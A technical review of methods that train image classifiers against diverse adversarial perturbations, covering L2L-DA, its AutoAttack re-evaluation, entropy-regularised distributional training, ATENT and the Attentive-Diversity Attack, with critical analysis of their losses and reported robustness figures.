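The loss worked well on images. On one task, turning label maps into photographs, it raised the average perceptual distance between outputs for the same input from 0.01 to 0.18, and a measure of mismatch with real photographs fell from 85.07 to 57.20. Giving the loss a much larger weight raised the distance only to 0.20 but increased the mismatch to 191. Variety and quality improved together at the smaller weight because real photographs are varied, but a classifier's loss doesn't reward variety in this way.

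L2L-DA's weights are 0.02 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller set of ImageNet photographs. The difference is partly due to scale. The ℓ2 distance between opposite corners of the ball is 16.8 on MNIST and 3.48 on CIFAR-10, so the same weight has a larger effect on MNIST. If the loss uses ℓ2 distance, the maximum reward (weight times distance) is still about five times larger on CIFAR-10.

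### Flipping pixels that don't matter

The basic ratio loss compares pixels. A four-pixel image with ε = 1 shows why this is a problem. Suppose the classifier errs if either the first or the second pixel rises by 1, and ignores the other two. The classifier's loss is then max(δ₁, δ₂), and it has two separate faults to find. The two codes are 2 apart. The last column uses the same ratio but counts only the first two pixels, as a stand-in for the classifier's internal features.

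| Generator | Output for z₁ | Output for z₂ | Ratio on pixels | Ratio on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | (1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Flips the ignored pixels | (1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1, −1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| Finds both faults | (1, −1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Every output in the table raises the classifier's loss by the same amount, so the pixel ratio can't distinguish one attack with two flipped pixels from two different attacks. If the classifier ignored eight pixels instead of two, flipping them all would give a ratio of 2.83, twice the reward for finding the second fault.

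Flipping pixels the classifier ignores is also easier to learn than moving from one fault to another, because it leaves the classifier's loss unchanged, while changing faults may require the generator to produce weaker attacks along the way. On MNIST, flipping these pixels may not even change the attacked image, because clipping to valid pixel values cancels negative perturbations on the black background.

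Yang and colleagues note that their loss can also use distances in feature space, which would solve the problem in this example. Kim and colleagues later applied a similar ratio to a classifier's attention maps.

### An independent test

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 published models, including the two that Jang and colleagues had released for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

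- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradients.

The new loss addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. When a classifier is very confident, the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes and rounding can erase it. In its untargeted form, the new loss is

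−(z_y − largest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

where z_y is the classifier's raw score for the true label. With scores of (10, 8, 4) and the first label correct, it equals −2/6. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged, but raises the classifier's stated confidence from 88% to almost exactly 100%. A classifier can therefore no longer look robust merely because its scores are large.

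The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for L2L-DA's classifiers and for those that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD.

| Classifier | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, nine labels | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2L-DA | 94.61 | 94.05 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 | 87.99 |
| MNIST, PGD | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| CIFAR-10, L2L-DA | 37.40 | 37.76 | 34.96 | 35.50 | 44.33 | 34.95 |
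| CIFAR-10, PGD | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

On MNIST, L2L-DA's claimed five-point lead over PGD training became a half-point deficit, which is too small to mean much. Results from the three gradient-based attacks nearly matched the claim, but those from Square Attack contradicted it: Square Attack fooled the classifier on at least 5.5% of the test digits where the nine-label version of Auto-PGD had failed.

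Square Attack reduced accuracy below the claimed figures for all nine MNIST classifiers in the test, so the problem isn't unique to L2L-DA. But the gap between Square Attack and the best gradient attack was largest for L2L-DA, at 5.56 points compared with 2.01 for the PGD-trained classifier. More restarts narrow the gap but don't close it. The untargeted version of Auto-PGD with the new loss and five random restarts reduced L2L-DA's accuracy to 92.15%.

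This result weakens the claim that the generator's perturbations comprehensively reveal a classifier's vulnerability. After training against those perturbations, the classifier still had many adversarial examples inside the same norm ball, and a random search could find them. The generator may have missed a whole kind of attack because it relied on gradients, or training may have distorted the classifier's loss so that gradients no longer point towards the remaining errors. In either case, the variety that the diversity loss rewarded was not enough to remove these errors.

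On CIFAR-10, the claimed accuracy was much closer to correct. The correction of 2.45 points is smaller than the 3.00 for the PGD-trained classifier, and 13 of the 49 deterministic classifiers in the test lost more than ten points. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts reproduced the claimed 37.40%. The untargeted version of the new loss, also with five restarts, lowered accuracy to 37.01%, while aiming at nine wrong labels lowered it to 34.96%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from trying different wrong labels, although nine runs also take more compute than five.

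Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining diverse attacks. A single attack may fail badly on some classifiers, and different attacks may succeed on different images. Only the first reason mattered for L2L-DA's classifiers. On each dataset, the best single attack came within 0.01 points of all four combined. But the best attack on MNIST was the worst on CIFAR-10, so a tester who used only one could have badly overestimated a classifier's robustness.

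It is harder to say whether L2L-DA is a better training method than PGD on CIFAR-10. Its classifier is nine points less robust than the PGD-trained one, which is a much larger network, a wide ResNet. Another defence in the test scored 33.70% on a ResNet-18 and 38.50% on a wide ResNet, so size could explain a good part of the difference. The test doesn't include a ResNet-20 trained with PGD, which would give a fair comparison.

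RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has since used AutoAttack to rank defences. The top defence in *Initial Query*, a copy of the leaderboard with entries up to early 2024, has a robust accuracy of 71.07%. It uses a large network and 50 million synthetic training images.

### Stopping at the best test result

Jang and colleagues state on their code page that they stopped training early based on test performance. Robust accuracy rises and falls during training, so keeping the version that scores best in repeated measurements on the test set partly selects for luck.

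This effect is probably small. With 10,000 test images and a true robust accuracy of 37%, the standard error is about 0.5 points. If their errors were independent, the best of 20 equally good versions would look about 0.9 points better than it really is. Errors measured on the same images are largely shared, so the gain from luck with the images should be smaller.

The choice of attack is a bigger worry. Early stopping keeps the version on which the chosen attack performs worst, and the attack may be failing because the gradients have become misleading. This could have contributed to the large correction on MNIST, though nothing shows that it did. AutoAttack corrects for this by using different attacks, but Croce and Hein used the same test set, so it doesn't correct for a version that did well on those images by chance. The usual solution is to set aside some training images and use them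 to decide when to stop.

### A generator that never sees the image

Baytaş and Deb think that giving a generator the image or its gradient makes it overfit to one small change around that image. Their generator receives only 640 random numbers, so its perturbations do not depend on the image being attacked. They also clip its output instead of using tanh, because they found that tanh pushed most entries to the limit and prevented variety.

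Their loss has no term that compares the outputs for different codes. It rewards the generator for increasing the optimal transport distance between the clean and attacked batches in the classifier's feature space. This distance is the average squared difference between the features of clean and attacked images, when each clean image is paired with a different attacked one so as to make that average as small as possible. For example, if two clean images have features 0 and 10 and the attack moves them to 3 and 13, the distance is 9. If the attack swaps them, to 10 and 0, the distance is 0 and the generator gets no reward, even though the classifier may now confuse the two images completely.

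To check for variety, they attacked every CIFAR-10 test image with 100 random codes and measured how far each attacked image was from the clean one in feature space. The average distance fell during training while its standard deviation held steady, and they conclude that the attacks stayed diverse. But that standard deviation measures how much the attacks differ in strength, so it would be large for a single pattern applied at 100 different strengths and zero for 100 unrelated attacks of equal strength.

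The table gives the CIFAR-10 robust accuracies, in per cent, that Baytaş and Deb report or quote. The last column gives accuracy under an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's method.

| Training attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with random input only | 65.24 | 48.62 | 27.54 |
| L2L-DA | 39.69 | 38.39 | 37.75 |
| PGD | 47.33 | 45.29 | 46.54 |

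They describe their classifier as more robust than both L2L-DA's and the PGD-trained one, but the last column contradicts this. Their classifier also loses almost 17 points when PGD takes 100 steps instead of ten, while the others lose about one or two. Since it keeps getting worse as the attack runs longer, a stronger attack would probably lower its accuracy further. They too chose the length of training at which they observed the best robustness.

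Rankings based on such figures can be very wrong. Baytaş and Deb note that L2L-DA falls short of the state of the art, and their table gives far higher scores to two gradient-based defences, feature scattering and adversarial interpolation. By the original claims, these defences were 23 and 31 points more robust than L2L-DA. Under AutoAttack, they scored 36.64% and 36.45%, less than two points above L2L-DA's 34.95%. Both also used larger networks than L2L-DA.

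Baytaş and Deb add the optimal transport distance to the classifier's loss, which trains the classifier to give clean and attacked images similar features. They also tested the method without this term. The classifier trained on the same kind of random perturbations then had a robust accuracy of only 24.55% against PGD with 20 steps, compared with 57.50% for the full method and 45.91% for PGD training. Most of the full method's measured robustness therefore came from the added term.

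## What changes when the generator is rewarded for entropy?

L2L-DA's diversity loss compares perturbations in pairs. Dong and colleagues instead reward the entropy of the whole distribution of perturbations around an image, and they train the classifier on draws from that distribution. This method, adversarial distributional training, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points over PGD training. But the version whose generator takes random noise as input gained the least of the three they tried, and much of the benefit may come from noise in the pixels rather than from different attacks.

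### The objective and its best distribution

The method replaces the single worst perturbation in the min-max problem with a distribution p over the norm ball:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ maximum over p of E_p[ L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ] + λ · H(p) ]

Here E_p is the average over perturbations δ drawn from p, and H(p) = −E_p[log p(δ)] is the entropy. The weight λ sets how much average loss the attacker gives up for a more spread-out distribution. At λ = 0, the best distribution puts all its probability on one perturbation, for the reason given earlier, and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. The entropy doesn't depend on the classifier's weights θ, so the classifier learns only to lower the average loss.

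If p can be any distribution on the ball, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Write L(δ) for the loss at δ, and define

p*(δ) = exp(L(δ)/λ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Taking logarithms gives L(δ) = λ log p*(δ) + λ log Z, and substituting this into the attacker's objective gives

E_p[L] + λH(p) = λ log Z − λ · E_p[ log( p(δ)/p*(δ) ) ]

The last average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so p* is the optimum.

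If the two maxima A and B, with losses of 1.0 and 0.9, are the only choices, the optimum makes A more likely than B by a factor of exp(0.1/λ). At λ = 0.1 this factor is e, or about 2.72, and A gets 73% of the probability. At λ = 0.01 it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and A gets nearly all of it. If the losses were equal, any entropy reward, however small, would give each maximum half the probability. In a continuous ball, the number of good perturbations around each maximum also matters. If the region around B were three times as large as the one around A, A would get only 48% at λ = 0.1.

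The effect of a given λ also depends on whether one sums or averages the entropy over the entries of δ. Suppose the loss is linear and equally sensitive to all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, and the best attack raises it by 3. The optimal generator then draws each entry independently, and its draws achieve on average a fraction coth(a) − 1/a of that increase. Here a is 3/(3,072λ) if the entropy is summed, as the definition requires, and 3/λ if it is averaged.

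| λ | Share of the best attack's rise, summed entropy | Share, averaged entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 31% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 67% |

Dong and colleagues write the entropy as a sum and set λ to 0.01, yet their learned distributions attack about as well as PGD. That result fits the right-hand column much better, so their experiments probably used an average instead of a sum, which would mean the entropy reward was mild.

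### Three ways to represent the distribution

Nobody can draw from p* directly, because that would require knowing the loss everywhere in the ball. Dong and colleagues therefore restrict p to one of three families with adjustable parameters.

The first is the slower method mentioned earlier, which fits the mean μ and standard deviation σ in δ = ε · tanh(μ + σr) to each image separately. For every training image, it takes seven steps of gradient ascent on μ and σ, averaging each gradient over five draws of r. It uses Adam with the momentum terms set to zero, which moves each parameter by the learning rate of 0.3 in the direction of the gradient's sign. This is close to PGD, except that the steps come before the tanh and the gradient comes from five noisy copies of the perturbation. If μ starts at 0, seven steps can move it no further than 2.1, where the tanh is 0.97. One epoch takes nearly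 five times as long as with PGD training.

In the second version, a network predicts μ and σ from the image and two gradients of the classifier's loss, one at the clean image and one at its FGSM example. It receives the gradients because Chen and colleagues had found that a generator given only the image does poorly.

In the third version, the network takes the same inputs plus a code of 64 numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and outputs the perturbation itself. Two dense layers expand the code into a 32 × 32 grid, which is added to the input as an extra image channel. Unlike the Gaussian versions, this version can switch between whole patterns. With either network, training is nearly twice as fast as with PGD because each batch needs only one generator update.

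Dong and colleagues also prove that alternating between updates to the attacker and the classifier is sound in principle. If the attacker finds the best distribution, and it is unique, holding that distribution fixed gives the correct gradient for the classifier. The proof requires densities that are bounded and don't change too abruptly. The Gaussian versions meet this condition if μ and σ are bounded, but the proof doesn't cover the noise-fed generator.

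### The density of a Gaussian after tanh

The Gaussian versions have a density that one can write down, which makes the entropy easy to estimate. For one entry, let u = μ + σr and δ = ε tanh(u). A small change in r changes δ by a factor of

dδ/dr = ε · (1 − tanh²u) · σ

The density of δ is the density of r divided by this factor. The standard normal density is exp(−r²/2)/√(2π), so

−log p(δ) = r²/2 + ½ log(2π) + log σ + log(1 − tanh²u) + log ε

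The joint density of independent entries is the product of their separate densities, so its negative log is the sum of their negative logs. Averaging this sum over draws of r gives the entropy.

The term log(1 − tanh²u) helps with the small gradients that tanh causes near the limit. Its slope with respect to μ is −2 tanh u, or about −2 at u = 3. The entropy reward therefore has its strongest effect on μ where tanh would otherwise shrink the noise the most. L2L-DA's pairwise ratio has no such term.

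The entropy reward for making pixels slightly noisier is more than 40 times the reward for finding another attack. Adding a second, equally likely attack to a distribution raises its entropy by at most log 2, or 0.69. Raising σ by 1% in all 3,072 entries raises it by 3,072 · log 1.01, or about 31, as long as σ is small enough for tanh to be nearly linear. Averaging over entries shrinks both rewards by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

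### When there is no density

The noise-fed generator has no density that anyone can compute, so Dong and colleagues reward a substitute. For a fixed image, the rules of entropy give

H(δ) = H(z) − H(z|δ) + H(δ|z)

where H(z|δ) is the uncertainty about the code that remains once one has seen the perturbation. The distribution of codes never changes, so H(z) is a constant. They treat H(δ|z) as a constant too, by imagining a narrow Gaussian of fixed width around each output. What remains is to make z easy to recover from δ. They train a second network, q, to predict a Gaussian distribution for the code from the perturbation. Since q can't beat the true conditional distribution on average,

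H(δ) ≥ E_z[ log q(z | g(x, z)) ] + constant

and the generator and q both learn to raise the right-hand side.

When the code has 64 numbers and the image has 3,072, the outputs lie on a surface of at most 64 dimensions. This surface has no volume in the full space, so the entropy on the left of the inequality is minus infinity. The bound makes sense only with the imagined Gaussian in place, and as the width of that Gaussian shrinks to zero, the constant also falls to minus infinity. The constant doesn't affect training, so in practice the term rewards only a recoverable code.

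A recoverable code rules out full collapse. It also discourages the generator from switching between just two patterns, because q could then recover only one bit of information about the code. Without a cap, L2L-DA's ratio loss can favour such a generator.

But the differences that reveal the code can be tiny. Suppose the generator always outputs the same perturbation, except that each of the code's 64 numbers shifts a different entry by up to 1% of ε. A good q could recover the whole code from these entries. Two such perturbations would typically be 0.002 apart, compared with 2.46 for two random corners of the ball, and rounding to whole pixel values would erase the difference. The reward also has no upper limit. It is about 204 when q predicts each number to within 0.01 and about 351 when q predicts each to within 0.001, although the perturbations need not be any more varied.

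No published result shows how varied the attacks from the third version's trained generator were. Dong and colleagues measured pairwise distances only for the per-image Gaussian and entropy only for the predicted Gaussian.

### Robust accuracy

The main test was on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Dong and colleagues trained the same wide ResNet with every method and attacked it in six ways: FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, PGD with momentum, PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss, and a feature attack. The feature attack tries to make the classifier's internal features for an image resemble those of an image from another class, and repeats this with 200 target images. The last column counts an image as correct only if all six attacks fail. All figures are percentages.

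| Training method | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | Feature attack | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91 | 58.30 | 49.40 | 50.46 | 48.26 |
| Gaussian fitted to each image | 86.89 | 60.41 | 51.69 | 52.38 | 50.56 |
| Network predicting the Gaussian | 87.82 | 62.42 | 51.26 | 52.04 | 50.04 |
| Noise-fed generator | 88.00 | 64.89 | 51.23 | 51.89 | 49.81 |

All three versions beat PGD training, but the noise-fed generator did not score highest. The order was the same on two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-100 the three versions scored 27.13%, 26.87% and 26.80%, against 24.49% for PGD training. On SVHN they scored 75.55%, 75.00% and 74.13%, against 73.38%. The gaps between versions are small, and Dong and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so the repeated order is better evidence than any single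 gap.

They suspect a generator has too little capacity to learn the right region for every image, whereas the slow version solves each image separately. They add that a more flexible family of distributions doesn't guarantee a better distribution, because training settles in local optima.

The FGSM column is consistent with this. Accuracy is lower under 100-step PGD than under FGSM by 8.9 points with PGD training, 8.7 with the per-image Gaussian, and 13.7 with the noise-fed generator. A classifier trained against a network that produces its attack in one pass seems to become especially good at resisting attacks that need little computation, but it loses that advantage against stronger ones.

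A comparison with Chen and colleagues' deterministic attacker better isolates the effect of the distribution, because Dong and colleagues trained it with the same classifier architecture and generator network. The resulting classifier had 47.14% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, about four points lower than the classifiers trained with either of their own generators, and lower than PGD training. So when training against a generator, a rewarded distribution appears to be much better than a single output. However, Dong and colleagues could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' published result, which was about five points higher.

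The gains don't seem to come from misleading gradients. Dong and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs at randomly shifted inputs. Under its strongest setting, accuracy was 54.37% for PGD training and 56.27%, 55.84% and 55.67% for the three versions, so all three kept their advantage. These figures are higher than those under gradient attacks, as expected if the gradients are useful.

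### Does the gain come from variety or from noise?

Dong and colleagues trained the predicted Gaussian with λ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Raising λ generally increased both entropy and robustness, until too large a value lowered robustness. The generator trained with λ at 0 had no reward for variety, which is the control that Jang and colleagues' experiments lacked, and comparing the other runs with it shows that the reward helps.

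In this version, extra entropy can only come from more independent noise in each entry around one learned pattern. The experiment therefore supports adding noise to an attack, but doesn't test whether the classifier benefits from attacks that exploit different faults.

The same doubt applies to the loss surface. Dong and colleagues plotted the loss around an image in the gradient direction and in a random one, and found it smoother and flatter after distributional training. They confirmed this on 1,000 test images with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the curvature in the most curved direction. They argue that training on diverse attacks produces the flatter surface and that the flatness improves robustness. But noise alone would flatten it too. If the noise in each entry has a small standard deviation s, the average loss is approximately

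L(δ) + ½ s² · (sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues)

so a classifier that minimises the average loss over noisy perturbations also learns to reduce the curvature. PGD training with the same amount of added noise would be the natural control, and the paper doesn't include one.

### Stronger baselines

The advantage over PGD training shrinks when PGD training improves. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with a recipe by Rice, Wong and Kolter, which stops training early and tunes the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With a larger classifier, PGD training scored 54.20% under 100-step PGD, and the three versions scored 55.01%, 54.58% and 54.43%. The noise-fed generator's lead fell from 1.83 points in the main experiment to 0.23, which is too small to distinguish from chance without repeated runs.

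Training details matter at least as much in the main experiment. The PGD-trained classifier that Mądry and colleagues released scored 44.89% under all six attacks, while the one that Dong and colleagues trained themselves scored 48.26%. This 3.4-point difference is larger than any gain from the distributions.

The method performed better when combined with TRADES. This defence minimises the loss on clean images plus β times the divergence between the classifier's outputs on clean and attacked images, so a larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under all six attacks.

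| Method | β = 1 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 47.75 | 52.64 |
| With a Gaussian fitted to each image | 49.05 | 54.21 |
| With a network predicting the Gaussian | 50.78 | 54.09 |
| With a noise-fed generator | 50.14 | 53.66 |

At β = 1 both networks did better than the per-image Gaussian, and limited capacity can't explain that result. The noise-fed generator still did worse in both columns than the network that predicts a Gaussian.

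Dong and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, but Mądry and colleagues' classifier and the feature scattering defence each scored about 0.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under the six attacks. If the distributional classifiers lost as much, they would score between 49% and 50%. This estimate is rough because AutoAttack lowered L2L-DA's score on MNIST by far more.

Either way, later defences score much higher. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) compares against a 2021 classifier by Gowal and colleagues that scores 63.38% under AutoAttack, apparently in the same setting, and the top leaderboard entry mentioned earlier reached 71.07%. An entropy reward might still improve such defences, but a gain of one or two points from 2020 doesn't establish that it would.

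### Sampling without a generator

One can also try to draw from the optimal density p* without restricting it to a family. Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, propose a method called ATENT that trains the classifier on attacked images x′ from the density

p(x′) ∝ exp( L(x′) − (γ/2) · ‖x′ − x‖² )

This is the same exponential form with λ = 1, and a penalty on distance takes the place of a hard limit. To draw samples, ATENT uses Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with fresh noise at every step:

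x′ ← x′ + η · [ ∇L(x′) + γ(x − x′) ] + √(2η) · s · r

Here η is the step size, r is standard normal noise and s scales the noise. For ℓ∞ attacks, a penalty on the norm changes only the entry with the largest deviation at each step, and training with it failed to converge. Jagatap and colleagues therefore clipped the final step instead.

Given enough small steps, this procedure samples the stated density only when s = 1. For other values, it samples the density with the exponent divided by s², which is equivalent to setting λ = s². Jagatap and colleagues set s to 0.001, so λ is one millionth, and the sampler would in theory end up at the higher of two maxima, 1.0 and 0.9, practically every time. Their CIFAR-10 settings, with η = 0.007 and ten steps, add noise with a total standard deviation of about 0.0004 per pixel value, roughly 1% of the limit. So in practice, ATENT is very close to an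 ordinary gradient attack from a random starting point.

The results fit that reading. On CIFAR-10, ATENT's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 57.23%, compared with 56.80% for PGD training with early stopping, 56.61% for TRADES and 57.39% for MART, another variant of adversarial training. Jagatap and colleagues reported the best robust accuracy they found across stopping points, so a lead of 0.43 points over PGD training is weak evidence that the entropy helps. They also used ATENT to attack their own classifier, and it was a weaker attack than PGD. The classifier got 59.69% of images right under ATENT and 57.23% under PGD.

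### A learned attacker with no entropy reward

The Gaussian attacker appears again in Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025). *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* describes the attacker as a random channel that turns a clean input x into an attacked input x′ with probability p(x′ | x, θ). The defender trains a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights, to predict well on average over this channel. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the channel always applies the worst perturbation and the network keeps a single best estimate of its weights.

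One of their channels is a network that takes in an image and its true label and predicts a mean and standard deviation for each pixel. They alternate between training this network to raise the classifier's loss and training the classifier, much as Dong and colleagues do. But they describe no entropy reward, so nothing keeps the standard deviations from shrinking. They also describe no projection onto a norm ball, so the perturbations may exceed any fixed limit. When they trained a classifier only on images from this network, its accuracy on clean digits fell to 59%.

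Training on half attacked and half clean images restored clean accuracy to 96%. The table gives MNIST accuracy under 50-step PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 2 for four classifiers, each trained partly on clean or merely noisy images.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| One gradient step | 14% |
| One gradient step plus Gaussian noise | 67% |
| Learned Gaussian attacker | 60% |
| Plain noise, and noisy single steps on three different losses | 70% |

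Arce and colleagues stress how well the learned attacker did without any assumption about the attack. The second row is more informative because it serves as something like the control that the distributional experiments lack. Adding fixed noise to the single-step attack raised accuracy by 53 points, and the learned distribution did no better. The gain is large partly because single-step training without noise is a weak baseline. Jagatap and colleagues list 72.94% for ordinary PGD training with the same dataset, norm and limit but a different network, which is higher than every figure in the table.

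### A generator that helps the classifier

A generator of bounded random noise need not be an attacker at all. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, feed a network an image and a Gaussian code and project its output onto a norm ball, just as an attacker might. But they train it to make the classifier more robust, with the aim of resisting attacks under several norms at once. For each batch, training goes as follows:

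1. Pick one type of attack at random and compute adversarial examples with it.
2. Let the generator add noise to the clean images.
3. Make a temporary copy of the classifier and update it once on the noisy images.
4. Measure the copy's loss on the adversarial examples, and change the generator's weights so as to lower that loss.
5. Generate new noise, then update the real classifier on the adversarial examples, with an extra term that rewards similar outputs for the clean, noisy and attacked versions of each image.

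Step 4 has the opposite sign from every generator described so far. For a small learning rate α, the loss of the temporary copy on the adversarial examples is approximately

L_adv(θ) − α · ( ∇L_adv · ∇L_noise )

where both gradients are with respect to the classifier's weights. The generator can lower this only by aligning the two gradients, that is, by producing noise that teaches the classifier roughly what the attack would have taught it. Whether the noisy image fools the classifier is irrelevant, so its outputs are generally not adversarial examples.

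Madaan and colleagues report better robustness across several norms than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. Picking one attack type per batch, instead of running them all, cut training time by a factor of four on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Their objective doesn't reward varied noise, so the generator could learn to ignore its random input. Even then, the term that rewards similar outputs would still train the classifier to treat the noisy and attacked versions alike.

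## Do diverse perturbations fool unseen models more often?

The most direct evidence that they do comes from the Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA), an image-specific generator by Kim and colleagues. ADA fooled unseen ImageNet classifiers more often than five gradient-based attacks. Its diversity loss compares a classifier's attention maps instead of pixels. However, the same loss also makes each perturbation disrupt attention more, so the experiments don't fully separate the effect of diversity from that of greater disruption.

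### Attacking the classifier's attention

ADA borrows its idea of attention from Grad-CAM, a method for finding which parts of an image drive a prediction. The last convolutional layer of a classifier outputs a stack of grids called channels, each of which records where some visual feature appears. If Fₖ is channel k and y_t is the classifier's score for the true class t, the channel's weight is

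αₖ = average of ∂y_t/∂Fₖ over all positions in the grid

and its attention map is

Aₖ = αₖFₖ

The map has large values where a feature is present and the score for class t depends on it. Kim and colleagues reason that different classifiers must all rely on the main object in the picture, so an attack that disrupts these features should transfer.

They also normalise each channel to put the channels on a similar scale. Suppose one channel has an attention value of 10 and another a value of 1, and a perturbation halves both. Without normalisation, the first changes by 5 and the second by only 0.5, so a generator rewarded for the total change would concentrate on the first.

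The generator takes in an image and a code z of 16 Gaussian random numbers. A clip keeps its output within the ℓ∞ limit. Training raises the sum of three terms:

L_cls + λ_attn · ‖A(x + δ₁) − A(x)‖ + λ_div · ‖A(x + δ₁) − A(x + δ₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

L_cls is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss on the attacked image. The second term, the attention loss, rewards the generator for moving the attention map away from the clean image's. The third term is L2L-DA's ratio loss computed on attention maps instead of pixels, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the perturbations for codes z₁ and z₂. Kim and colleagues set λ_attn to 10 and λ_div to 1,000.

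### Success on unseen classifiers

Kim and colleagues used each of four ImageNet classifiers in turn as the surrogate on which to build attacks, then tested the attacks on all four and on VGG16. Each attack could change pixel values by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the test set had 1,000 images. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The "unseen ensemble" averages the output probabilities of the four classifiers other than the surrogate. FIA, a gradient attack that disrupts features of the main object, was the best of the five baselines on this ensemble for every surrogate.

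| Surrogate | ADA, unseen ensemble | FIA, unseen ensemble | ADA, surrogate itself | FIA, surrogate itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 85.3 | 77.6 | 96.1 | 98.5 |
| Inception-v4 | 79.5 | 78.3 | 97.7 | 95.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 85.9 | 74.8 | 93.0 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-v2 | 80.6 | 74.1 | 94.0 | 99.9 |

ADA's lead over FIA averages 6.6 points. The 1.2-point lead from Inception-v4 is too small to mean much with 1,000 images, but the other three leads are substantial. ADA also beat every baseline on 13 of the 16 pairs of a surrogate and a single unseen target. Its worst result was from Inception-v4 to Inception-ResNet-v2, where it succeeded on 67.6% of images and FIA succeeded on 78.5%.

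Kim and colleagues give two reasons to think that ADA overfits less to its surrogate, and both hold only in part. They say that ADA is generally weaker than the baselines on the surrogate, but it beat FIA on two of the four surrogates, including the one that gave it its largest lead on unseen models. They also say that its lead grows as the target's architecture becomes less like the surrogate's. That was true with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where ADA led FIA by 4.7 points on Inception-v4 and 9.6 on VGG16. But with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, its lead was larger on Inception-v4 (12.3 points) than on VGG16 (7.5).

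A measurement of internal features supports their explanation better. FIA moved the features of the surrogate, Inception-v3, an average distance of 0.978 from those of the clean image, and ADA moved them 0.859. On ResNet-v2, which neither attack had used, FIA's distance fell to 0.693 and ADA's rose to 0.963, so FIA's effect was more specific to the surrogate.

ADA kept its advantage at smaller limits of 4, 8 and 12, where it led FIA by an average of 7.7 points on the unseen ensemble. The results were mixed against two adversarially trained classifiers. ADA fooled one of them on 62.3% of images and FIA fooled it on 63.5%. Against the other, ADA succeeded on 38.7% and FIA on 34.4%.

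None of these comparisons isolates the effect of diversity, because ADA differs from the baselines in other ways. Its generator was trained on 10,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, whereas a gradient attack optimizes each perturbation on a single image. A network that attacks thousands of images with the same weights may learn patterns that work on many images, and these could transfer better even if the random code had no effect on its output.

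The success rates also appear to count one draw per image, since Kim and colleagues don't describe trying several codes and keeping one that succeeds. An attacker who can't query the target couldn't tell which draw worked anyway. So any benefit of diversity in this test must come from training, where the diversity loss may stop the generator from settling on a perturbation that works only on the surrogate.

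### Diversity or disruption?

In the most relevant experiment, Kim and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, held the attention weight at 10, and varied the diversity weight from 0 to 10,000. Adding the diversity loss generally raised success on unseen classifiers, with the best results at 1,000. Compared with that setting, a weight of 100 did better against Inception-v4 but much worse against the other targets, which they attribute to overfitting to the Inception family. Success fell at 10,000 because the generator produced more varied but less damaging perturbations.

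They then held the diversity weight at 1,000 and varied the attention weight from 0 to 1,000. The attention loss also improved transfer, and a weight of 10 worked best overall. So each loss seems to improve transfer when the other is present.

But the diversity loss rewards disruption as well as variety. By the triangle inequality,

‖A(x + δ₁) − A(x + δ₂)‖ ≤ ‖A(x + δ₁) − A(x)‖ + ‖A(x + δ₂) − A(x)‖

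Two attacked maps can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the clean map. For example, suppose the attention map were a single number, equal to 0 for the clean image, that an attack could move only as far as 1 or −1. The diversity loss would be highest when one code gave 1 and the other gave −1, and both values disrupt attention as much as possible. The generator would therefore learn to disrupt attention even without an attention loss.

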